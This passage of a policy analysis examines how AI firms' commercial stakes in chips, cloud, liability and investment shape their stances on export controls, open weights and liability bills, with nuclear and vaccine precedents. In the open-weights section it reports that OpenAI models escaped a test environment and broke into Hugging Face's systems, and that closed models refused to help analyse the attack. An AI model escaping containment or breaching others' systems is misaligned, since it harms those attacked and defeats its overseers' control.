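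Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American technology, because cutting them off encourages them to develop their own. He may be right, but Nvidia would have reason to say this even if he were wrong. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that AMD joined Nvidia in lobbying the White House to remove or soften chip export provisions in the annual defence bill. The agreement between these competitors suggests that selling chips influences their position more than one chief executive's opinions do.

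Microsoft's position has depended on whose chips a rule would restrict. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips could go to most countries. Microsoft asked the Trump administration to loosen the limits for countries where Microsoft wanted to build data centres. Anthropic, which had no data centres in those countries, wanted the rule kept and tightened. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

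Export controls can apply to AI models as well as chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), the Diffusion Rule covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but not open weights. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for less than three weeks. Anthropic's support for chip controls is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept export controls that lose it customers.

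#### The three chip bills of 2026

Congress is close to passing three more chip measures as part of the defence bill. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) describes them and reports significant opposition from the technology industry to all three:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of AI chips to countries such as China, and ban sales of the most advanced ones for 18 months.
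- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.

Nvidia's products give it different reasons to care about each bill. The Overwatch Act could reduce its sales, but perhaps not by much at first, because the government already keeps its Blackwell chips out of China. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s CEO Jensen Huang Draws a Hard Line on China* that Huang has also said China should not have Blackwell or its successor. The MATCH Act might help Nvidia by holding back Chinese chipmakers, though it would hurt the companies that sell them chipmaking machines.

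Nvidia seems to have taken different positions on chip tracking in public and in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, so this rests on Foster's account. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct the association's lobbying, so it is harder to treat the association's view as separate from Nvidia's.

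In November, news broke of Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Huang told Congress he does not believe he gave her sensitive information. Lawmakers and advocates said the news made the chip measures more likely to pass, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

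On 30 November, the day before Huang's first session with lawmakers, Nvidia said it would support congressional efforts to limit which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) calls this a pivot, though it was a partial one at most. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Huang's written statement the next day still argued against tighter controls. Nvidia sold the same products as it had a month earlier, so political pressure explains the change better than ownership does.

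*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the three bills needed, agreed on 3 December to attach them to the defence bill.

### The GAIN AI Act

The clearest split between Nvidia and its customers was over the GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025. The bill would have required chipmakers to certify that they had met American demand before exporting advanced AI chips to China or other countries of concern.

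Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, American customers want 90 and Chinese customers want 30. Divided in proportion to demand, 75 chips would go to Americans and 25 to the Chinese. Under the act, Americans would get all 90 they want and the Chinese the remaining 10. Nvidia would sell 100 chips either way, but it might get a lower price because American buyers would no longer have to bid against Chinese ones. Its Chinese customers would also have more reason to switch to local suppliers.

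Microsoft backed the act publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff they supported it, according to a newspaper report relayed by Reuters. Anthropic also supported it. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Google and Meta took no position.

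Besides priority for American buyers, the act's supporters favoured a clause that would have let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, according to investingLive. This would have made it easier for Amazon and Microsoft to equip their data centres abroad. The act would have restricted Nvidia's exports to Chinese customers while loosening the rules for its American customers.

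Nvidia argued that the GAIN AI Act would distort the market and lead to tighter restrictions later. Its opposition had some independent support. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objects that the act would have covered even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In the Senate's version, the duty to serve American customers first did not depend on how dangerous a chip was, so the act was at least as much about supply as about safety.

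The Senate passed the defence bill with the GAIN AI Act in it by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, but the vote is weak evidence of support for the act, which was in a package of amendments that leaders considered uncontroversial. The House version of the bill did not include it. David Sacks, acting for the White House, urged senators to drop the act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Negotiators left it out in December, which Lawfare attributes to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia. Nvidia was not solely responsible, because the administration already had its own plan to sell American chips around the world.

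### Identity checks on cloud customers

A company that cannot buy an export-controlled chip may be able to rent one in another country. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that was to use 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecom company had bought them for about $100 million. The Remote Access Security Act would let the US government apply export controls to this kind of rental.

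A law restricting who can rent chips would require cloud owners to check who their customers are and turn some away. The checks are a per-unit cost. Large cloud companies already know a good deal about the businesses that rent thousands of chips from them, but smaller providers may not, particularly if they rent out chips through intermediaries. A cloud company with few Chinese customers could lose little from the law, and could gain if it drove business away from less careful competitors.

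Microsoft's record fits this. In 2023 it proposed that governments license the data centres that run the most capable models, and that providers verify who uses those models. SB 1047 is a less helpful test because neither Microsoft nor Amazon took a clear public position on it in its own name. Both had a direct reason to oppose the bill, since it would have made the operators of large computing clusters identify certain customers.

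Nvidia has more to lose, because it sold the chips that foreign cloud companies rent to Chinese customers. Even so, it announced in November that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia may have preferred to design the checks itself before Congress did. Its customers would also do much of the work.

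### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promoted an open letter published on Microsoft's page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that the first 25 signers included Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signers, including Amazon, AMD and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

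The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix more flaws in models they can inspect. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power. Helping them get computing power would also mean more business for companies that sell chips or rent out data centres.

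Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Dario Amodei published a reply on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that harmless ones were a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would do little about his main worries, because neither the Chinese military nor a terrorist is a legitimate American business. He asked for three other measures:

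- The government should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop the smuggling.
- It should deter large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei says this lets Chinese companies build much better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

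Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. His main objection was that wide access might well help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where an attacker with a very capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus while a vaccine campaign could take years. He wanted tests to settle the question.

An incident that month gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open ones. This supports the letter's claim that defenders need models they control, but closed developers could solve much of the problem by giving vetted defenders a version that does not refuse.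 The break-in also showed what a capable model can do without safeguards, which is why Amodei wants models tested before anyone publishes their weights.

#### Did money decide who signed?

Axios argues that the industry is dividing by economic interest, with infrastructure companies in favour of open weights and frontier developers more sceptical. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and that these sales matter more as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit builds its product on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones. Its president said that Chinese models could put pressure on prices.

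OpenAI does not fit this account, because it sells closed models, as Anthropic does, but still signed the letter. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a precedent for the government deciding which models companies could offer. The letter also did not commit anyone to publish a model or accept a new duty, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and keep their best models closed. Ten days before the letter, Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

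Anthropic's proposals only partly fit its business interests. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its competitors with little harm to Anthropic, but mandatory testing would apply to its own models too. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have removed some of its cheapest competition, yet Amodei argued against it. He may have thought a ban was unlikely to last, or that asking for one would look bad, but a company that cared only about protecting its prices would probably have said nothing.

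### Does heavy spending make owners resist?

Macedoni and Weinberger found that companies with expensive equipment and heavy debts tend to oppose regulation. This suggests that the AI building boom should make the companies that own the chips and data centres more hostile to safety rules. Amazon and Microsoft alone are spending $400 billion on AI, according to a Fortune article that Forlini linked to in July 2026.

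Suppose a company spends $60 billion on equipment that stays competitive for five years. The equipment loses $1 billion in value every month, whether or not anyone uses it. A rule that halted training for three months could therefore waste up to $3 billion, compared with the $8 million a year that outside evaluations cost in the earlier example. If the company had borrowed the money, it would also owe interest during the halt. The company could reasonably accept the evaluations but fight hard against the halt.

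The waste would usually be smaller, because many of the chips could do other work. It would be largest for data centres that companies built only for training. Federal proposals that would let the government block a release are closer to this kind of rule than any of the state laws. A developer whose model was blocked could still train another, but the next model would be a riskier investment.

So far, spending on data centres does not predict whether a company accepts or resists safety rules. Amazon, which spends more on data centres than Meta, signed the whole EU code, while Meta refused to sign. xAI was building a giant data centre in Memphis when Musk endorsed SB 1047. OpenAI, which then rented nearly all its computing power from Microsoft, opposed the bill.

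Renting computing power can also constrain a company. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. A buyer with such a commitment may owe the money even if a regulator delays its models. Anthropic therefore had a lot to lose from delays when it endorsed the Massachusetts proposal, though that proposal would not let the state order delays.

### Where ownership fails to predict

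The table compares the positions each company took with those one would expect from what it sells. Such predictions are easier to make after the fact, so the matches deserve less weight than the mismatches.

| Company | Expected on the GAIN AI Act | Actual position | Expected on open weights | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Oppose | Opposed | Defend | Signed |
| Microsoft | Support | Supported | Defend | Signed |
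| Amazon | Support | Supported privately | Defend | Signed |
| Google | Support | No position | Unclear | Signed |
| Meta | Support | No position | Defend | Signed |
| Anthropic | Support | Supported | Favour limits | Did not sign, but opposed a ban |
| OpenAI | Support | Unknown | Favour limits | Signed |

Google and Meta buy very large numbers of AI chips, so they should have wanted priority over Chinese buyers. Google designs many of its own chips, which would make priority for Nvidia's less useful to it, but Amazon does too, so this may not explain Google's position. Meta has no large cloud business, so the exemption for trusted exporters might have been less useful to it. Either company may also have stayed out of the dispute because it depends on Nvidia for chips or on the White House for other things.

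Ownership is least useful for predicting a company's position on rules that do not change how much computing anyone buys. Huang warned against state AI laws on the same December 2025 visit to Washington when he argued against the GAIN AI Act, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. A transparency law such as SB 53 would hardly affect chip sales. Huang may have worried that stricter laws would follow, or he may have shared the administration's view of state regulation.

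The companies also have stakes in each other, which makes it hard to say what any of them stands to lose from regulation. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. They found that some companies hold several roles at once, and that money or products sometimes return to the organisation they came from. The map leaves out private deals, so the companies are probably more closely connected than it shows.

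Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and rent computing power to it. A strict rule on training could reduce the rent they collect and the value of their Anthropic shares. Both could rise under a rule that Anthropic met more easily than its competitors did. Google would also have to obey either rule as a developer. These ties have not produced a common position. Amazon and Google signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic did not, and Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic endorsed.

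## Do companies that can be sued for more want more regulation, or less?

A company that fears lawsuits may support or oppose regulation, depending largely on whether the rule would protect it in court. Nuclear companies and vaccine makers accepted federal schemes that limited claims against them. AI developers show no such clear pattern. OpenAI probably faces more lawsuits over harm to its users than any other frontier developer. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from claims over catastrophes, but in May it disavowed that protection.

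### How a rule can lower or raise the risk of a lawsuit

A company's liability exposure is the amount it could have to pay for harm its products cause. A safety rule lowers that exposure if the law caps damages or treats compliance as a defence. Even without such a clause, a company that met an official standard can use its compliance as evidence before a jury.

The same rule can raise a company's exposure to lawsuits. Once the law requires a safety plan, a company's failure to follow its plan may be evidence of carelessness. Published test results can also show that a company knew of a danger and released the model anyway, and the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts would produce many such documents. A company might therefore accept a duty to test its models but insist that only the attorney general can sue over a breach, as under SB 53.

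### What a cap on damages is worth

Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and the developer is liable for all of it. On average, the harm is $50 million a year. A company that can pay $500 billion would bear the full cost. A company that can pay only $10 billion would go bankrupt and leave $40 billion of the harm uncompensated, so its average cost is $10 million a year.

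*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a company treats any liability greater than its assets as equal to its assets. The value of a liability cap to a company therefore depends on its assets.

| Cap on damages | Average yearly cost to the $10 billion company | Average yearly cost to the $500 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
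| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million |

A $10 billion liability cap saves the richer company $40 million a year and the poorer one nothing, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. A rule that makes compliance a complete defence also favours the richer company. If the rule costs $20 million a year to follow, the richer company gains $30 million and the poorer one loses $10 million.

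Caps can also discourage precautions. For example, a precaution might cost $20 million a year and prevent an average of $25 million of harm by halving the risk. Without a cap, the richer company would take the precaution because it would save $25 million, while the poorer one would save only $5 million and skip it. With a $10 billion cap, neither would have a financial reason to take it.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder when a company is liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, than when it is liable however careful it was. If the precaution cost $8 million, the poorer company would still skip it under the stricter rule, because the precaution would save it only $5 million. Under a negligence rule, the company would take the precaution, because doing so would free it from all $10 million of its expected claims.

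The poorer company also has little reason to insure itself fully. Four-fifths of a fair premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements may keep companies with few assets out of the market. A rich developer could welcome compulsory insurance for that reason.

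Google and Microsoft have large, profitable businesses that claimants could pursue, so on this reasoning they should want a cap more than OpenAI or Anthropic does. The difference has narrowed, as Anthropic was reportedly raising $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation in May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. But much of that value depends on future profits, which might disappear if Anthropic's own model caused a catastrophe, and a cap would not restore them.

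### Nuclear power and the Price–Anderson Act

American companies gained the right to own nuclear reactors in 1954. That year Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress that an accident might cost more than any contractor or insurer could pay. He asked the government to cover claims above the limits of private insurance.

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the bargaining that followed. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, said his company was large enough to begin building a reactor without federal insurance, though smaller companies might not be. By March 1956 he said it would build the reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start building.

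The remark about smaller companies conflicts with the example above, in which the poorer company gains least from a cap, but that example includes only average costs. Managers of a small utility may care far more about keeping the company in business, and lenders may refuse to finance a plant if one accident could bankrupt its owner.

Insurers had never offered another American industry more than $15 million of cover. They formed pools that could offer about $60 million per nuclear plant, and said the government was responsible for anything larger. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted the government to cover all further claims. Senator Clinton Anderson doubted that Congress would agree to an unlimited commitment. His committee's staff director suggested $500 million instead, because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

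The Commission later estimated that the worst accident at a 200,000-kilowatt plant could cause up to $900 million in property damage. Consolidated Edison was planning a larger plant, but the bill's figure stayed at $500 million. Representative Chet Holifield objected that the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety, and pointed out that hard-headed insurers would not cover the full risk.

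The bill stalled in 1956 amid a dispute over government-built reactors and passed the next year. *Public Law 85-256* (U.S. Congress, 1957) required owners of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get, and the government covered up to $500 million more. The law capped the combined liability of everyone involved in an accident, including the reactor's suppliers, at the sum of the private insurance and the government's coverage.

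Owners paid the government $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat a power reactor could produce. At the Commission's rough conversion rate, that came to $12,000 a year for a plant generating 100,000 kilowatts of electricity. This was a fair price for $500 million of cover only if the chance of a full payout was about 1 in 42,000 a year, and nobody had enough experience with reactors to know whether it was.

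The same law also increased regulation of the industry. It required an expert committee to review the safety of every proposed power reactor and publish its report, and it required the Commission to hold a hearing on each licence.

The cap has since risen to about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the industry now pays damages up to that amount. The site's own insurance covers the first $500 million, and after that the operators of 95 reactors can owe up to about $166 million per reactor. A company could therefore have to pay for an accident at a competitor's plant, which gives it a reason to want strict supervision of the whole industry.

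Supporters say the scheme guarantees victims prompt compensation, while critics call it a subsidy. Claims have never gone beyond the first layer of insurance, so the cap is untested. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay victims more than that.

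### The vaccine injury act of 1986

In 1976 vaccine makers and their insurers refused to take part in a national swine flu campaign until Congress moved the liability to the federal government. In the early 1980s parents filed more and more lawsuits over the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Education Week (1987) put serious injuries at one in 310,000 DTP shots, but lifelong care for an injured child was expensive, and insurance and vaccine prices had risen steeply.

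Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986 (reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan*, 2010). Families must first apply to a federal programme that pays for injuries regardless of fault. They can reject the award and sue, but the manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. The law presumes that warnings were proper if they met the FDA's requirements, so obeying the regulator became a defence in court.

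Lawmakers put off deciding how to fund compensation, and vaccine makers tried to keep their share small. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported that an industry coalition opposed letting the compensation fund borrow from the Treasury. The coalition wanted an administrator to suspend or reduce payments if money ran short, which would have left injured families with the risk of a shortfall. Merck pushed for a fee on each vaccine based on that vaccine's record of claims. Merck did not make DTP, so it had reason to prefer this to an equal fee on every dose.

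According to the Pink Sheet, the price of Lederle's DTP vaccine fell from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, and Lederle executive Ronald Saldarini credited the compensation programme and a decline in lawsuits. Buyers also paid a new tax of $4.56 a dose to fund compensation, so their total cost fell by only about 13%. Lederle had an interest in praising the programme, but *Response to Vaccine Immunity* (2020) also concludes that the act reduced manufacturers' exposure to liability.

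Both laws gave injured people something in return for limiting their claims. The nuclear act set aside money for them, and the vaccine act spared them from proving fault.

### How legislators cut liability from SB 1047 and the EU's plans

California's SB 1047 was an early attempt to write liability for AI catastrophes into law. As the final vote approached, opponents warned that its technical requirements and potential fines would stifle innovation, Fortune (2024) reported. By then, amendments made in August had already made the bill much milder. They removed a requirement that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and a provision letting the attorney general seek penalties for careless safety practices before any harm occurred. They also changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", which is close to what negligence law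 already requires.

The remaining penalties were large. A first violation that caused serious harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run. A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of similar companies. Anthropic had asked for the quality of the plan to count, which would have helped any developer with a better plan than its competitors.

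OpenAI sent its letter against the bill days after legislators announced these cuts, so the harsher liability provisions cannot have been its only objection.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Under it, if a company had breached certain duties, including some in the AI Act, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI output that caused the harm. The company would then have had to prove otherwise. Technology trade associations urged the Commission to drop the proposal, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

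AI companies still face some liability in Europe. A revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, and courts can presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules. A company could therefore support an EU safety rule but worry that claimants would use a breach of it to argue that its product was defective.

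### Bills to expand or limit liability in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed both reducing and expanding AI developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many claims over errors when professionals such as doctors use their models. Developers would have to publish technical information to qualify. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would also increase developers' legal exposure.

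Some states have tried to make lawsuits easier. California passed a law in 2025 that stops companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted on its own. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would let people sue developers over defective designs, poor warnings and broken promises about a product.

### The Illinois shield bill

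Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. It covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It applies only if the model helped create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

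A developer would not be liable for such a catastrophe if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan, followed the plan before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests. Carelessness alone would not be enough for victims to win. The conditions do not require the developer to keep following its plan after release, when most people would be using the model.

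Under the bill, a careless developer whose model caused 99 deaths could have faced ordinary lawsuits, but one whose model caused 100 might have owed nothing. Unlike the nuclear and vaccine laws, the bill provided no fund for victims and required no insurance.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who thought the bill was too lenient on developers. Anat Lior of Drexel University noted that courts typically hold companies liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on stronger liability bills, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

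OpenAI said it supported the bill's approach because it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

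#### OpenAI's retreat

In mid-May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444. According to Transformer, Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had previously said nothing about the safe harbor, and some people had taken its silence as an endorsement.

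That explanation fits poorly with the bill's text. SB 3444 requires developers to publish a safety plan only if they want the shield, so without the shield the bill would do very little. The sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". A developer could meet the publication conditions by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, the same two routes that OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept in 2025.

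OpenAI may still have cared more about those routes, as it had in 2025, and only tolerated the shield. But its policy staff are unlikely to have overlooked the bill's main provision.

The bill was unlikely to pass anyway. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group opposed the bill and chose the question, so the exact figure deserves some caution. SB 3444 missed its deadline on 22 May and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

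SB 315, the audit law that both companies endorsed, grew out of the bill that Anthropic had preferred to SB 3444. Governor JB Pritzker had signed SB 315 by 6 July (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

### Lawsuits against OpenAI and the insurers' response

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company also faces more than a dozen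 private suits, including one from the family of a school shooting victim.

SB 3444 would have given OpenAI almost no protection from these claims, because they concern harm to individuals and fall far below the bill's threshold. A company trying to escape its current lawsuits would have asked for a different kind of liability protection.

Insurers have become wary too. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to settle claims, because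 they could not buy enough insurance.

In the 1950s, a similar shortage led utilities to demand a government scheme before they would run nuclear reactors. AI developers have kept releasing models without such a scheme, so they have less power to bargain for protection by refusing to go ahead, and lawmakers have less reason to hurry.

### Have the most exposed companies taken distinct positions?

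Public criticism and the poor prospects of SB 3444 explain OpenAI's retreat better than lawsuits do. The company already faced private suits when it backed the bill, and it disowned the liability shield before any of the state suits listed above. Its later opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations does fit a fear of lawsuits, since a critical report could help someone suing the company, but OpenAI gave other reasons.

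Anthropic's opposition to the shield went against its narrow financial interest, because the bill would have protected Anthropic too. It was also consistent with the company's 2024 request that California rely on penalties after a disaster instead of enforcement beforehand. But the bill was unpopular, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it. Anthropic also risked little by supporting liability for harm to children. It requires users of its Claude chatbot to be adults, so OpenAI probably had more to lose from that provision.

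The richest developers have not behaved as the example predicts. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would save the most from a cap on catastrophic damages, but none of them was prominent in the fight over SB 3444. They may have judged that the bill would fail, or worked through trade associations. They may also think a catastrophe is too unlikely for a cap to be worth much. If the chance were one in a million a year, the $10 billion cap would save even the company that can pay $500 billion only $40,000 a year.

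## What do investors want, and how do they spend on it?

An investor's holdings explain some positions on AI safety rules but not others. Venture capitalists with stakes in many start-ups have mostly opposed the rules, as their holdings would suggest. But Google, which owns part of Anthropic, opposed the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic endorsed. In the 2026 US elections, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million to a network that wants light regulation, and Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a rival group, but neither side has achieved much with the money.

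### What each kind of investor should want

A venture capital firm buys stakes in many young companies, hoping that a few become very valuable. SB 53 exempts most of these companies. The few that outgrow the exemption earn nearly all of the firm's profit, but their compliance costs would be modest. Losing access to open-weight models would probably matter more to the firm, because it would raise costs across the whole portfolio.

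An investor with one large stake in a frontier developer should want roughly what the developer wants, including any strict rule that the developer can meet more easily than its competitors. An investor that also owns part of a competitor has less reason to support such a rule. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, when it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If a rule moved customers from one company to the other, Microsoft's gain on one stake would partly offset its loss on the other.

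Cloud companies that both invest in an AI developer and rent computers to it will probably resist limits on training but care little about a requirement to publish a safety plan.

A diversified shareholder has the most to lose from an AI disaster. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, with $2 billion of it in frontier developers. A safety rule lowers the developers' value by 5%, but cuts the chance of a disaster that would destroy a fifth of the whole portfolio by one percentage point. The fund loses $100 million on the developers and avoids an average loss of $200 million. An investor whose only holding is a $2 billion stake in a developer also loses $100 million, but avoids an average loss of at most $20 million, which is 1% of its stake. The fund should therefore support the rule, and the other investor should oppose it.

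The answer changes if the rule also hurts chip makers and cloud companies. If the fund had $30 billion in AI companies of all kinds and the rule lowered their value by 5%, it would lose $1.5 billion. According to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), tech stocks fell after the November elections because investors feared that data centres would be built more slowly. That fear had little to do with testing models, but the fall shows how political news about AI can affect ordinary people's savings.

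### How actual investors compare

Andreessen Horowitz fits the prediction for a venture firm. The firm and OpenAI both supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 and the Senate rejected, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). When Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the law made allowances for start-ups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop models. The firm also owns shares in OpenAI, which gives it a second reason to resist strict rules.

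Y Combinator, which funds very early start-ups, organised a letter against SB 1047 in June 2024 that more than 100 founders signed. Hardly any of them would have trained a model costing over $100 million, so the bill's direct costs can't have been their main worry. It was more likely to hurt them by leading developers to stop publishing the open models that start-ups use.

Amazon and Microsoft have said little about state transparency laws, as one would expect of cloud companies. Google's opposition in Massachusetts is more surprising for an investor in Anthropic. It seems to have put its interests as a developer ahead of its interests as an investor, and the size of its stake may explain why. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, so it would gain 14 cents from every dollar a rule added to Anthropic's value but lose a full dollar for every dollar the rule cost its own AI business.

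A few investors have backed safety rules. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. A pause would have hurt Anthropic too, so protecting his investment does not explain why he signed. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in Anthropic and has long funded research and advocacy on AI risk. Both men were worried about AI before they invested and may have chosen Anthropic for that reason.

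Diversified shareholders have been much quieter than the example would predict. A fund that campaigns for a rule pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other investor. Some shareholders have pressed companies directly, as others did with oil companies. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General backed a proposal that Apple disclose more about its use of AI, and it won more than a third of the vote. But voting for disclosure at one company is very different from supporting a law. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so many more diversified funds may soon own part of a frontier developer.

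### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

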